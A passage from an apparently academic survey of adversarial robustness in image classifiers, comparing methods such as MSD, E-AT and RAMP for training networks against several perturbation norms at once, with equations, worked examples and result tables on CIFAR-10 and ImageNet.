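Geometry explains part of the asymmetry between the two directions. An l2 or l-infinity set contains small perturbations of every kind, including a slight change to a single pixel, but a 20-pixel set contains no perturbation that changes the whole picture, however faint. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so 52 changes of at most 20 pixels each can add up to a dense one. A network may withstand each of these changes alone and fail when they are combined, so even perfect robustness to 20-pixel attacks would not guarantee robustness to even the faintest dense attack.

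### Indirect evidence from l1 training

Networks trained on l1 perturbations do much better against dense attacks than networks trained on sparse perturbations. Scionis and colleagues tested an l1 network from Jiang and colleagues, which scored 62.2% under the l2 attack and 35.5% under the l-infinity attack. The attack used to train it could spread changes over many values, so its scores are weak evidence about the effects of l0 training.

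*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) provides evidence that training on one norm can undo robustness to another. Jiang and Singh took a CIFAR-10 network that already had l-infinity adversarial training and trained it for one more epoch on l1 perturbations. Its l-infinity robustness on the training pictures dropped sharply, though not below that of an undefended network. Training on l1 alone still leaves Jiang and colleagues' network with 35.5% l-infinity robustness, so the two kinds of robustness compete but can coexist. Jiang and Singh also cite Engstrom and colleagues and Schott and colleagues for the stronger claim that robustness to one kind of perturbation can increase vulnerability to others.

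An experiment could directly measure how fast sparse training reduces robustness to dense attacks by continuing to train an l-infinity network on 120-pixel attacks and testing it against both kinds of attack after every epoch.

### Between l1, l2 and l-infinity

Ten of the eleven l-infinity networks in Scionis and colleagues' study are more accurate under the l2 attack than under the l-infinity attack they trained for. They average 65.6% under l2 and 60.7% under l-infinity. The usual l2 budget is small, less than a third of the l2 norm of a shift of 8/255 in every input value, so the gap doesn't mean that l-infinity training works better against l2 attacks than against l-infinity attacks.

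The same eleven networks average only 10.2% under the l1 attack. Croce and Hein found a similar pattern for an l-infinity network in 2021. Jiang and Singh cite Kang and colleagues (2019) for the observation that robustness to one norm need not transfer to another.

The study contains two pairs of networks in which the same group trained one network on l-infinity perturbations and the other on l2 perturbations. In Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's pair, both networks are ResNet-18s.

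| Group | Trained against | l1, 12 | l2, 0.5 | l-infinity, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli | l-infinity | 5.3% | 65.7% | 57.6% |
| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli | l2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | l-infinity | 4.7% | 59.3% | 51.0% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | l2 | 26.2% | 70.3% | 29.6% |

In the first pair, l2 training lowers l-infinity accuracy by 13.5 points and raises accuracy under the l1 attack by 37.8. In the second, the loss and the gain are both about 21 points. The lowest score is higher with l2 training in both pairs. The perturbation sets slightly favour it, because the l2 set contains every l1 perturbation of size up to 0.5, while the l-infinity set contains all of them only up to size 0.031. But l1 perturbations of size 12 are far larger than either limit, so robustness to them depends on what the networks learn as well as on which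 perturbations they were trained on.

Testing at a fixed budget can also understate a network's robustness. The l1 network scores 62.2% under the l2 attack, lower than nine of the eleven l-infinity networks, but its l2 area score is 73.9, and none of theirs exceeds 60.5. At small budgets, a network's score depends largely on its accuracy on clean pictures, which l1 training reduces a lot. At larger budgets, the l1 network resists l2 attacks much better than the l-infinity networks do.

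On ImageNet, Scionis and colleagues took ten networks trained against l-infinity attacks and tested them with budgets of 40 in l1, 3.0 in l2 and 4/255 in l-infinity. Five of them score 1.7% to 8.6% under the l1 attack and 1.4% to 6.5% under the l2 attack. The other five score 34.5% to 40.9% under l1 and 20.3% to 34.3% under l2. Robustness to l-infinity attacks doesn't explain the split, since a network by Chen and colleagues and one by Debenedetti and colleagues score 45.2% and 46.0% under the l-infinity attack but 8.6% and 36.0% under the l1 attack. The network's design or other details of its training must make a large difference, so a row of the first table describes typical networks and not a fixed effect of the training norm.

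Scores under l2 attacks are all lower on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, probably in part because the attack budgets are unequal. Shifting every channel of every pixel by 4/255 in a 224 by 224 image produces a perturbation with an l2 size of about 6.1. The ImageNet l2 budget of 3.0 is about half of that, whereas the CIFAR-10 budget is 29% of the corresponding size. By this measure, the l2 attack on ImageNet is stronger relative to the perturbations used in training.

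### Comparing budgets by volume

Jiang and Singh propose a general way to compare budgets. They treat the attack whose set has the larger volume as the stronger one, since it has more room to search, and they expect the sharpest conflict between the two largest sets. At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, they name l-infinity and l1 as that pair. The standard formulas for the volumes in $n$ dimensions are

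$$V_\infty = (2\epsilon_\infty)^n, \qquad V_2 = \frac{\pi^{n/2}\epsilon_2^n}{\Gamma(n/2+1)}, \qquad V_1 = \frac{(2\epsilon_1)^n}{n!},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With $n = 3{,}072$, the l-infinity set has the volume of a cube with edges of 0.063, the l2 set that of a cube with edges of 0.037, and the l1 set that of a cube with edges of 0.021. The l1 set is therefore the smallest of the three, by a factor of more than $10^{700}$.

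Volume is a poor guide to the strength of an attack because it describes typical perturbations, while an attacker looks for the rare ones that concentrate the change where it does the most damage. A random point of the l1 set has an l2 size of about 0.31, well inside the l2 budget, and would rarely fool a robust network. The measured scores still support Jiang and Singh's choice of pair. Networks trained on l-infinity perturbations score about 10% on average under the l1 attack, the lowest average for any of these three norms.

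### Averages over many attacks

Some studies summarize a model's results against many attacks in a single number. MultiRobustBench (Dai et al., 2023) tests 16 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, for a total of 180 tests per network. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that, in this benchmark, accuracy under the worst attack was lower than random guessing would achieve, which is 10% on a dataset with ten classes.

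Accuracy below random guessing is less dramatic than it sounds, because an attacker can make a network wrong every time. The worst case over 20 attack strengths also depends on how strong the strongest one is. A single l1 attack at the usual budget leaves five of Scionis and colleagues' eleven l-infinity networks below 10% accuracy.

The paper on Auto-ART, Talluri's program for testing robustness, reports a figure of 23.5 percentage points for ten l-infinity networks from RobustBench, but describes it in two ways. The abstract describes it as the gap between average and worst-case robustness. The body describes it as the mean drop from a network's l-infinity accuracy to its accuracy under the worst norm, and gives the gap between average and worst case as 11.2 points. The body's description fits the other numbers, because the average over norms is 12.3 points below the l-infinity accuracy,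 and the further 11.2 points to the worst case bring the total drop to 23.5.

Two captions also give a drop of 23.5 points for state-of-the-art networks, or for one network by Wang and colleagues, which has an l-infinity accuracy of 70.7%. One caption gives this drop as the reason for a lower rating, after the network had passed a threshold of 40%. But a 23.5-point drop from 70.7% would leave the network at 47.2%, still above the threshold.

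Even on the most consistent reading, the figure probably greatly understates the damage at the usual budgets. Talluri tested l1 budgets of 1, 3, 5 and 10, all smaller than the usual 12, and used only one l1 attack, an older method called EAD. The eleven l-infinity networks in Scionis and colleagues' study, several of them from the same groups as Talluri's ten, average 60.7% accuracy under the l-infinity attack and 10.2% under the l1 attack, a drop of more than 50 points. Union accuracy is lower still if some pictures are classified correctly under the l1 attack but misclassified under another.

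## Training one model against several kinds of attack

A network trained on one kind of attack usually does badly under another, so the obvious remedy is to train it on several. This takes a lot of computation, because generating the attacks already accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training, and each further kind adds to it. An update that helps against one attack may also undo what the network has learned about another. Methods for joint training differ mainly in how they divide a limited amount of training between the attacks. Most of them combine the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 in l1, 0.5 in l2 and 8/255 in l-infinity.

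### All attacks or only the worst

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two losses for training on perturbation sets $S_1, \dots, S_n$, which they call "max" and "avg":

$$\max_{k}\,\max_{\delta\in S_k} L(\theta, x+\delta, y), \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\,\max_{\delta\in S_k} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The max and avg strategies both run every attack on every picture. Max then trains only on the perturbation with the highest loss, while avg trains on all of them. Suppose the l-infinity attack raises a picture's loss to 2.0, the l1 attack to 1.9 and the l2 attack to 0.4. Max trains on the l-infinity perturbation and discards the l1 perturbation, even though its loss is almost as high. Avg uses both, but it gives the same weight to the l2 perturbation, which the network already resists. Max directly targets union accuracy, and avg targets average accuracy. With three attacks, either strategy takes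 about three times as much computation as adversarial training against one.

In one set of experiments, training a network on the strongest attack for each example (the "max" strategy) usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training a separate network for each attack. The result was much worse on MNIST, where a network trained on gradient-based l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks seemed to resist all three, but gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy to 52%.

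Tramèr and Boneh trace this failure to the l-infinity part of the training. Most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so a network can remove l-infinity noise by rounding each pixel to the nearer extreme. Rounding also makes the network's output flat around each picture, so the l1 and l2 attacks used in training have no useful gradient to follow. These attacks fail, and the network learns little from them. An attacker can still fool the trained network by flipping a few pixels from black to white or from white to black.

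### Choosing the norm at every step

Max and avg run each attack separately from start to finish. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, merge the attacks into one, which they call multi steepest descent (MSD). At every step, MSD tries one move in each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most:

$$\delta_p = \Pi_{S_p}\big(\delta + v_p(\delta)\big) \;\text{ for } p \in \{1, 2, \infty\}, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \arg\max_{\delta_p} L(\theta, x+\delta_p, y).$$

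Here $v_p$ is the steepest step in norm $p$, and $\Pi_{S_p}$ moves the result back into the permitted set for that norm.

Take an input with four values and budgets of 0.1 in l-infinity, 0.15 in l2 and 0.25 in l1. The perturbation so far is (0.15, 0, 0, 0), and the gradient there is (1, 5, 5, 7), which has length 10. The l-infinity step moves every value by 0.05. The l2 step has length 0.1 and follows the gradient. The l1 step puts a change of 0.1 on the value with the largest gradient. If the gradient predicts the loss exactly, the three candidates compare as follows:

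| Norm | After the step | After the projection | Rise in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | (0.20, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.80 |
| l2 | (0.16, 0.05, 0.05, 0.07) | (0.127, 0.040, 0.040, 0.056) | 0.77 |
| l1 | (0.15, 0, 0, 0.10) | (0.15, 0, 0, 0.10) | 0.70 |

MSD chooses the l-infinity candidate, even though this cuts the first value from 0.15 to 0.10. The next step starts from there and may use another norm, whereas a separate l1 attack would have had to keep using l1. The projection for the norm chosen at the last step keeps the final perturbation within that norm's budget. In practice, MSD spreads the l1 step over several values, since changing one at a time is slow.

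All three candidates use the same gradient, so each step needs three forward passes but only one backward pass. Training therefore takes about twice as much computation as training with a single norm.

MSD reached a union accuracy of 58.4% on MNIST, compared with 42.1% for max and 34.9% for avg, with budgets of 0.3 in l-infinity, 2.0 in l2 and 10 in l1. It was also easier to tune, exceeding 50% in about four tenths of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried, while max exceeded 40% in only a tenth. The first layers of the max and avg networks had learned more filters that round pixel values, and gradient-free attacks caused most of those networks' failures.

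On CIFAR-10, the paper reports a union accuracy of 47.0% for MSD, against 40.6% for avg, the better of the two older methods. Both figures are for 1,000 test images and an l-infinity budget of 0.03. A year later, Croce and Hein had a much stronger l1 attack. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021), they trained the same type of network, a PreActResNet-18, with all three methods.

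| Method and study | Clean | l-infinity | l2 | l1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max, Maini and colleagues | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Max, Croce and Hein | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| Avg, Maini and colleagues | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Avg, Croce and Hein | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| MSD, Maini and colleagues | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |
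| MSD, Croce and Hein | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |

The 43.9% was measured on a newly trained network, so we can't infer from it how the original one would do under the newer attacks. MSD's l1 accuracy is 3.5 points lower in the later study, which is consistent with a stronger l1 attack. But its l-infinity accuracy is also 3.1 points lower, and in both studies the union accuracy is only one point below the l-infinity accuracy. The l1 attack therefore explains little of the drop in union accuracy. The slightly larger l-infinity budget and a better l-infinity attack probably explain more.

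Max changed far more, gaining nine points and matching MSD, probably because a better l1 attack is also better for training. With a weak l1 attack, max seldom selects a useful l1 perturbation. When Maini and colleagues trained a network on l1 perturbations alone, it had only 7.9% accuracy under their full set of l1 attacks, while the l1 network in the later study had 59.5%.

### One attack for each batch

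Madaan and colleagues (2021) reduced the computation to that of a single attack by choosing one of the three norms at random for each batch. Croce and Hein's extreme norm adversarial training (E-AT) also runs one attack per batch but leaves out l2. It relies on the result that a linear classifier robust to the usual l1 and l-infinity attacks also resists l2 perturbations of size up to about 0.61.

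E-AT gives more batches to the attack that the network handles worse. It keeps running averages of the error under each attack and chooses l1 with probability

$$\frac{\text{err}_1}{\text{err}_1 + \text{err}_\infty}.$$

If the network fails on 92% of pictures under the l1 attack and on 52% under the l-infinity attack, 64% of the batches use the l1 attack. As the l1 error falls, the split becomes more even.

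The method works best for briefly fine-tuning a model that is already adversarially trained. Croce and Hein took a PreActResNet-18 trained against l-infinity attacks and trained it for three more epochs with each method. The ranges are standard deviations over five runs.

| Method for the extra epochs | Clean | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (l-infinity training only) | 83.7% | 7.7% | 151 |
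| Random choice of norm | 83.5% | 41.0 ± 0.3% | 161 |
| Avg | 84.2% | 40.6 ± 0.4% | 479 |
| Max | 82.2% | 42.2 ± 0.6% | 466 |
| MSD | 82.2% | 42.6 ± 0.2% | 306 |
| E-AT | 82.7% | 42.2 ± 0.8% | 160 |

E-AT matches max with about a third of the compute, and its three epochs take eight minutes. Choosing the attack at random is only about a point worse, so most of the saving comes from running one attack per batch rather than from choosing it well.

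Fine-tuning makes joint training practical for networks that would take a great deal of computation to train from scratch. Three epochs raised the union accuracy of a WideResNet-70-16 by Gowal and colleagues, one of the networks most robust to l-infinity attacks at the time, from 8.1% to 51.2%. On ImageNet, a single epoch raised the union accuracy of XCiT-S, a small vision transformer, from 2.7% to 26.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 72.8% to 68.0%. The ImageNet perturbations were limited to 255 in l1, 2 in l2 and 4/255 in l-infinity. However, Croce and Hein report that fine-tuning an ordinary, non-robust network gives poor robustness and low clean accuracy.

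Leaving l2 attacks out of training is safe only if deep networks behave roughly like linear ones. This was tested by fine-tuning a network with several pairs of l1 and l-infinity budgets, all with the same product. For a linear classifier, every pair protects against l2 perturbations up to about the same size, 0.6. Without assuming linearity, the guaranteed size ranges from 0.13 to 0.44, depending on the pair. The measured l2 robustness was similar for all the pairs, as the linear theory predicts.

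E-AT's shortcut of leaving l2 perturbations out of training works less well when the l2 budget is larger. Jiang and Singh raised the budget to 1.5, well beyond 0.61, and trained networks from scratch. E-AT's l2 accuracy and union accuracy were both only 25.5%, while max, which also trains on l2 perturbations, reached a union accuracy of 35.6%.

### Keeping old robustness while learning new: RAMP

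Fine-tuning a network on l1 perturbations quickly reduces its l-infinity robustness, and E-AT only partly slows this decline. RAMP, Jiang and Singh's method, aims to prevent it by adding a loss term that encourages the network to give similar outputs under both attacks, and by including updates from ordinary training on clean images.

The method first selects two norms to train on by comparing the volumes of the perturbation sets. At the usual budgets, the paper chooses l1 and l-infinity, though the cross-tests support this pair better than the volume formulas do. The formulas do agree with the paper's choice of l1 and l2 when the l-infinity budget is reduced to 2/255, and with its choice of l2 and l-infinity when the l2 budget is raised to 1.5.

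Let $q$ be the norm the network already resists and $r$ the other one. For each picture, RAMP runs both attacks and records the class probabilities $p_q$ and $p_r$ that the network gives to the two attacked versions. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\max} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \in \gamma} \text{KL}\big(p_q^{(i)} \,\|\, p_r^{(i)}\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\max}$ is the max loss for the two attacks, and $\gamma$ contains the $n_c$ pictures in the batch that the network still classifies correctly under the $q$ attack. The second term, called logit pairing, penalizes the network for answering differently under the two attacks.

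Suppose there are two classes and the network gives "truck", the correct one, a probability of 70% under the l-infinity attack and 40% under the l1 attack. The max loss trains only on the l1 version, where the loss is $-\ln 0.4 = 0.92$. Nothing in that term protects the correct answer under the l-infinity attack. The pairing term is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.18,$$

and it shrinks as the two answers become more alike. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value for fine-tuning, the total is 1.01. If the l-infinity version were misclassified too, the pairing term would leave the picture out, since there would be no correct answer to preserve.

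The other part combines clean and adversarial training. From the same starting parameters, RAMP trains one copy of the network for an epoch on clean pictures and another for an epoch on attacked ones. This gives two updates for each layer, $g_n$ and $g_a$. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, RAMP keeps the clean update, multiplied by the cosine of the angle. Otherwise it discards the clean update for that layer. The new parameters are

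$$\theta + \beta\,\max\big(\cos(g_n, g_a),\, 0\big)\,g_n + (1-\beta)\,g_a, \qquad \beta = 0.5.$$

Suppose a layer has only two parameters, with $g_a = (1, 0)$ and a clean update $g_n = (3, 4)$. The cosine between them is 0.6, so RAMP scales the clean update to (1.8, 2.4), then averages it with $g_a$ to get (1.4, 1.2). Jiang and Singh call the scaling step gradient projection, but it shortens $g_n$ without changing its direction, whereas a true projection of $g_n$ onto $g_a$ would give (3, 0).

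They also give a theoretical reason why this might help. An update estimated from a finite training set differs from the ideal one by some error. For very large networks, they find that mixing in the clean update changes the squared error by approximately

$$-\beta(2-\beta)\,A + \beta^2\tau^2 B,$$

where $A$ is the squared error of the adversarial update, $B$ is that of the clean update, and $\tau$ is the sine of an angle that they expect to be very small. With $\beta = 0.5$, the mixture is better whenever $\tau^2 B$ is less than $3A$. The saving comes from halving the weight of a noisy update, which leaves only a quarter of its squared error. The experimental gain is modest. In training on l-infinity attacks alone, the clean updates raised robust accuracy from 47.4% to 48.3% and clean accuracy from 84.2% to 84.5%. They cost little, since an extra clean epoch takes 6 seconds and an adversarial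 one 78. Overall, RAMP costs more than E-AT and less than max.

The next table compares the two methods for fine-tuning networks that already had l-infinity training. The ImageNet budgets are again 255, 2 and 4/255.

| Pictures and network | E-AT: clean, union | RAMP: clean, union |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 (Gowal and colleagues) | 89.6%, 51.6% | 90.6%, 53.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (Gowal and colleagues) | 89.8%, 50.5% | 89.4%, 52.9% |
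| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 (Carmon and colleagues) | 89.3%, 47.9% | 89.2%, 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 85.3%, 41.6% | 84.3%, 43.3% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S | 68.4%, 23.4% | 66.0%, 29.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 58.2%, 17.8% | 55.6%, 20.9% |

RAMP has the higher union accuracy on every network, by 1.7 to 5.7 points, but on ImageNet its clean accuracy is about two and a half points lower. The largest network, WideResNet-70-16, gains no more than the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, although Jiang and Singh write that the improvement grows with network size.

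These E-AT figures for ImageNet are also lower than those in the original paper, which gives 26.7% for XCiT-S and 21.7% for ResNet-50. The RAMP study used the full AutoAttack, while the E-AT study used only two of its attacks, and each study fine-tuned its own networks. Comparing RAMP's 29.1% with the original 26.7% would give RAMP a lead of 2.4 percentage points, less than half its lead in the side-by-side test.

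When training starts from scratch on a PreActResNet-18, RAMP's lead almost disappears. RAMP reaches a union accuracy of 44.6 ± 0.6% with $\lambda = 5$ and 44.0 ± 0.2% with $\lambda = 2$. Max reaches 44.0 ± 0.7%, a figure Jiang and Singh took from the E-AT paper. So RAMP is probably a better way to fine-tune, but from scratch it may have no advantage over the simplest worst-case method except needing less compute.

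### The price of union robustness

To measure how much robustness a model loses through joint training, we compare it with specialists that use the same type of network and face the same test. The E-AT paper trained three PreActResNet-18 specialists from scratch, each on one norm. Against the attack it was trained on, the l-infinity specialist scored 48.1%, the l2 specialist 68.7% and the l1 specialist 59.5%. The table shows how many points each joint method falls below these scores. The RAMP row, with $\lambda = 5$, comes from the later study.

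| Method | Short of the l-infinity specialist | Short of the l2 specialist | Short of the l1 specialist | Clean | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avg | 7.3 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 84.6% | 40.1% |
| Random choice | 7.4 | 0.7 | 5.5 | 83.9% | 40.4% |
| E-AT | 5.1 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| MSD | 3.2 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 81.1% | 43.9% |
| Max | 2.4 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 80.4% | 44.0% |
| RAMP | 2.1 | 2.9 | 11.2 | 81.2% | 44.6% |

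The highest union accuracy of any single-norm specialist is 22.1%, and even the weakest joint method nearly doubles that. The remaining loss of accuracy is moderate. The best union accuracy is 3.5 points below the l-infinity specialist's accuracy against l-infinity attacks alone. The joint methods' clean accuracy is 3 to 8 points below that of the specialists, which classify 84.0% (l-infinity), 85.9% (l1) and 88.9% (l2) of clean pictures correctly.

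The three shortfalls add up to between 13.6 and 16.2 points for every method. The methods therefore differ less in total robustness than in how they divide it among the norms. Those with the best union accuracy give up the most l1 robustness to protect l-infinity robustness. This works because the l-infinity attack is the hardest at these budgets, and most pictures that fail under the other attacks also fail under it. Max's accuracy is only 1.7 points lower against the union of all three attacks than against the l-infinity attack alone. With a smaller l-infinity budget, l1 might become the hardest attack, and the same strategy would then be wrong.

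The loss in robustness looks larger for the WideResNet-70-16. After three epochs of E-AT, its accuracy against each specialist's own attack was 11.3 points below the l-infinity specialist, 3.5 below the l2 specialist and 11.9 below a version fine-tuned for l1. Its union accuracy was 14.4 points below the l-infinity specialist's 65.6% accuracy against l-infinity attacks. Part of the gap is surely due to the short training, since Croce and Hein found that union accuracy keeps improving with more epochs. Nobody in these studies trained such a large network jointly from scratch, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain.

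On MNIST, joint training loses accuracy mainly against l-infinity attacks. In tests by Maini and colleagues, MSD was within 5 percentage points of the models trained only against l1 or only against l2 attacks, but its accuracy under the l-infinity attack was 62.7%, compared with 90.3% for the model trained only against that kind of attack. If a network can defend against l-infinity noise by rounding pixels, joint training has to remove that defence.

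### Separate experts for separate norms

A network could keep several sets of parameters and choose between them, rather than make one set compromise between norms. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) does this with a mixture of experts, where some layers exist in several versions and a small router picks one version for each input.

They begin with one network trained on l1 perturbations and one trained on l-infinity perturbations, with parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. A curve connects the two:

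$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\omega + t^2\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \leq t \leq 1.$$

At $t = 0.5$, for example, the parameters are a quarter $\theta_1$, half $\omega$ and a quarter $\theta_2$. Training adjusts $\omega$ with MSD so that the networks all along the curve are robust. Updating only the 30% of parameters that seem to matter most cut the time for this stage by 36%. Zhang and Wang then take the networks on the curve that do best on clean pictures and under each of the three attacks. They copy three layers from each network as experts, share the remaining layers, and train the experts and the router together.

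On CIFAR-100, with a WideResNet-28-10 and the usual budgets, the mixture has a union accuracy of 18.2%, compared with 15.2% for MSD and 15.9% for ERMC, an older method that uses a single network from such a curve. Its clean accuracy is also higher, at 58.3%, compared with 54.7% for MSD and 55.7% for ERMC. On ImageNet-100, with a small vision transformer and budgets of 75 in l1, 2 in l2 and 4/255 in l-infinity, union accuracy is 39.7% for the mixture, 35.8% for MSD and 37.5% for ERMC. The comparison leaves out max, E-AT and RAMP, and the extra experts give the mixture more parameters than the other two methods.

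Attackers can also target the router. Zhang and Wang designed an l-infinity attack that steers the router toward the expert best at l1 while also fooling that expert. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 14.6% under this attack, compared with 19.7% under AutoAttack with the same budget. If the 14.6% is for the complete network, the network's true union accuracy is no higher than that, and it no longer outperforms MSD and ERMC. On ImageNet-100, accuracy under the same attack was 38.2%, still slightly above ERMC's union accuracy.

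The method for choosing experts limits this weakness by accepting only networks whose lowest score under the three attacks is within two points of the best on the curve. Relaxing the limit to ten points on ImageNet-100 raised l-infinity accuracy under AutoAttack to 47.5% but lowered it to 15.7% under the targeted attack. Specialization can therefore raise a network's score on a standard test while making the network easy to break.

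### More attacks, and attacks that appear later

Max and avg become impractical when there are many attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model on 21 attacks: one for each of the three norms, one based on perceptual distance, and 17 that imitate effects such as fog, snow, blur or JPEG compression. Its method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling, runs one attack per batch and treats the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to learn which slot machines pay best while playing them.

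Each attack $v$ gets a score

$$e^{\alpha R_v} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{N_v}},$$

where $N_v$ is the number of times training has used the attack and $N$ is the total for all attacks. The reward $R_v$ is higher if the loss under attack $v$ has been falling quickly, and if losses under other attacks tended to fall after training on $v$. The probability of choosing an attack is proportional to its score times a weight set by the user. Suppose that after 1,000 batches, one attack has a reward of 0.02 and 100 uses, and another has a reward of zero and only 10 uses. With $\alpha = 10$, their scores are $1.22 + 0.37 = 1.59$ and $1 + 1.18 = 2.18$, so the neglected attack is still the more likely choice.

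On CIFAR-10, the bandit gave a weighted average accuracy of 51.8% over all the attacks, compared with 51.4% for random choice and 51.5% for avg. These differences are about the size of the variation between runs. Its average over the three norms was lower than with random choice, at 52.9% compared with 53.8%. Fine-tuning took 40 minutes, compared with 13 hours for avg, but random choice also takes 40 minutes, so the bandit adds little on this dataset. In their main results, Wang and colleagues report averages and not union accuracy, which could be much lower with 21 attacks.

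In their preliminary tests on a network already trained against l-infinity perturbations, three epochs of training on l1 or l2 perturbations improved robustness to most of the imitated effects, but training on most of those effects reduced robustness to l1, l2 and l-infinity perturbations.

A defender may also learn of an attack only after deploying the network. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, train on one attack for 100 epochs and then fine-tune for 10 epochs whenever a new one appears. The attacks in their experiments include l2 and l-infinity perturbations, StAdv (which shifts pixels slightly) and ReColor (which changes colours). In both stages, they add a penalty

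$$\lambda \max_{x' \in C(x)} \|h(x') - h(x)\|_2,$$

where $h$ gives the network's raw scores for the classes and $C(x)$ is the set of attacked versions of $x$. This works much like the TRADES penalty, with a plain distance in place of the divergence.

The penalty rests on a theorem. With probability at least $1-\rho$, the difference in average loss between two attacks is at most

$$M_1 \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(D_1(x_i) + D_2(x_i)\big) + M_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\rho)}{2n}}.$$

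$D_1$ and $D_2$ are the furthest that each attack can move a picture's scores, $n$ is the number of pictures, $M_1$ limits how fast the loss changes with the scores, and $M_2$ is the largest possible loss. With 10,000 pictures, $\rho = 0.05$ and $M_2 = 1$, the last term is only 0.014, so the bound depends mainly on the score distances, which are small when the network scores attacked pictures almost the same as clean ones. The theorem does not apply directly to accuracy, because accuracy jumps when an answer changes from right to wrong, and no finite $M_1$ can limit that jump. The penalty also covers only attacks that the defender already knows, so $D_2$ for a future attack can stay large.

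Dai and colleagues report that the penalty raised union accuracy over l2, StAdv and ReColor attacks by 5.48 points compared with the same training without it. In separate tests of the fine-tuning stage, the gain was up to 7.85 points. Replacing the attack in the penalty with random noise saves time and helps in initial training, but is not enough to preserve robustness to earlier attacks during fine-tuning.

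### Few-pixel attacks and patches

None of these methods trains on few-pixel attacks or adversarial patches. Maini and colleagues say they chose l1 over l0 because each value can change by at most 1, which makes an l1 attacker stronger than an l0 attacker with the same budget. That is true when the budget counts single values, but the usual l1 budget of 12 is far too small to cover an attack on 20 colour pixels.

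Joint training does give some sparse robustness all the same. Croce and Hein tested WideResNet-28-10 networks on an l0 attack, on patches, and on frames, which overwrite the border of the picture:

| Trained on | Clean | l0 | Patches | Frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | 94.4% | 0.1% | 8.1% | 2.6% |
| l-infinity | 81.9% | 7.3% | 21.6% | 26.2% |
| l2 | 87.8% | 13.2% | 25.0% | 17.7% |
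| l1 | 83.5% | 40.9% | 41.3% | 21.1% |
| l1 and l-infinity (E-AT) | 79.1% | 39.5% | 37.7% | 30.5% |
| All three norms (max) | 80.1% | 35.1% | 34.6% | 32.7% |

E-AT keeps nearly all of the l1 specialist's robustness to the l0 attack and does better than the specialist on frames, although its training included none of these attacks. Jiang and Singh also test on an unseen l0 attack, but theirs must be much milder, because it leaves an l-infinity network with 55.5% accuracy. RAMP has the same accuracy under that attack.

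Max, avg and random choice could include sPGD as another attack without other changes. MSD would need more work, because projecting one of its candidates onto 20 pixels at every step would undo most of the progress made by the dense steps, and the attack would rarely move from a dense perturbation to a sparse one.

Training one network against both l-infinity and 20-pixel attacks could still work, even though networks trained on either one do very badly under the other. In the joint-training study, the network trained only on l-infinity attacks did about as badly under l1 attacks, with 6.3% accuracy, but training on both norms brought the union accuracy above 40%. A reasonable first experiment would be to fine-tune an E-AT network with sPGD as a third attack, then measure its accuracy on the union of l-infinity, 20-pixel and patch attacks.

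## Guarantees that hold against every attack in a budget

A better attack can lower a measured robust accuracy, as patch attacks did for the sTRADES network. A certificate, by contrast, is a proof that no perturbation within the budget can change the classifier's answer for a particular picture. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the answer is correct and has such a proof. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the best known attack.

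It is hard to prove that an ordinary network resists every attack in a budget, so researchers usually build a classifier that makes the proof easy. This lowers clean accuracy, and the proofs often cover only small budgets. When certified accuracy is low, the classifier may be vulnerable, or it may be robust and the proof too weak to show it.

### Voting on a few random pixels

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, make many copies of a picture, each of which keeps only $e$ randomly chosen pixels and blanks out the rest. A network trained on such copies classifies each one, and the most common answer becomes the final classification. An attacker who changes a few pixels can affect only the copies that keep at least one of them, so the network's answers for all the other copies stay the same.

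If the picture has $d$ pixels and the attacker changes $k$, the share of copies that keep at least one changed pixel is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-k}{e}\Big/\binom{d}{e}.$$

The fraction is the number of ways to choose $e$ pixels that avoid all the changed ones, divided by the number of ways to choose any $e$ pixels. No class can gain or lose more than $\Delta$ of the votes, so a correct class with more than $\tfrac12 + \Delta$ of them keeps its majority whatever the attacker does.

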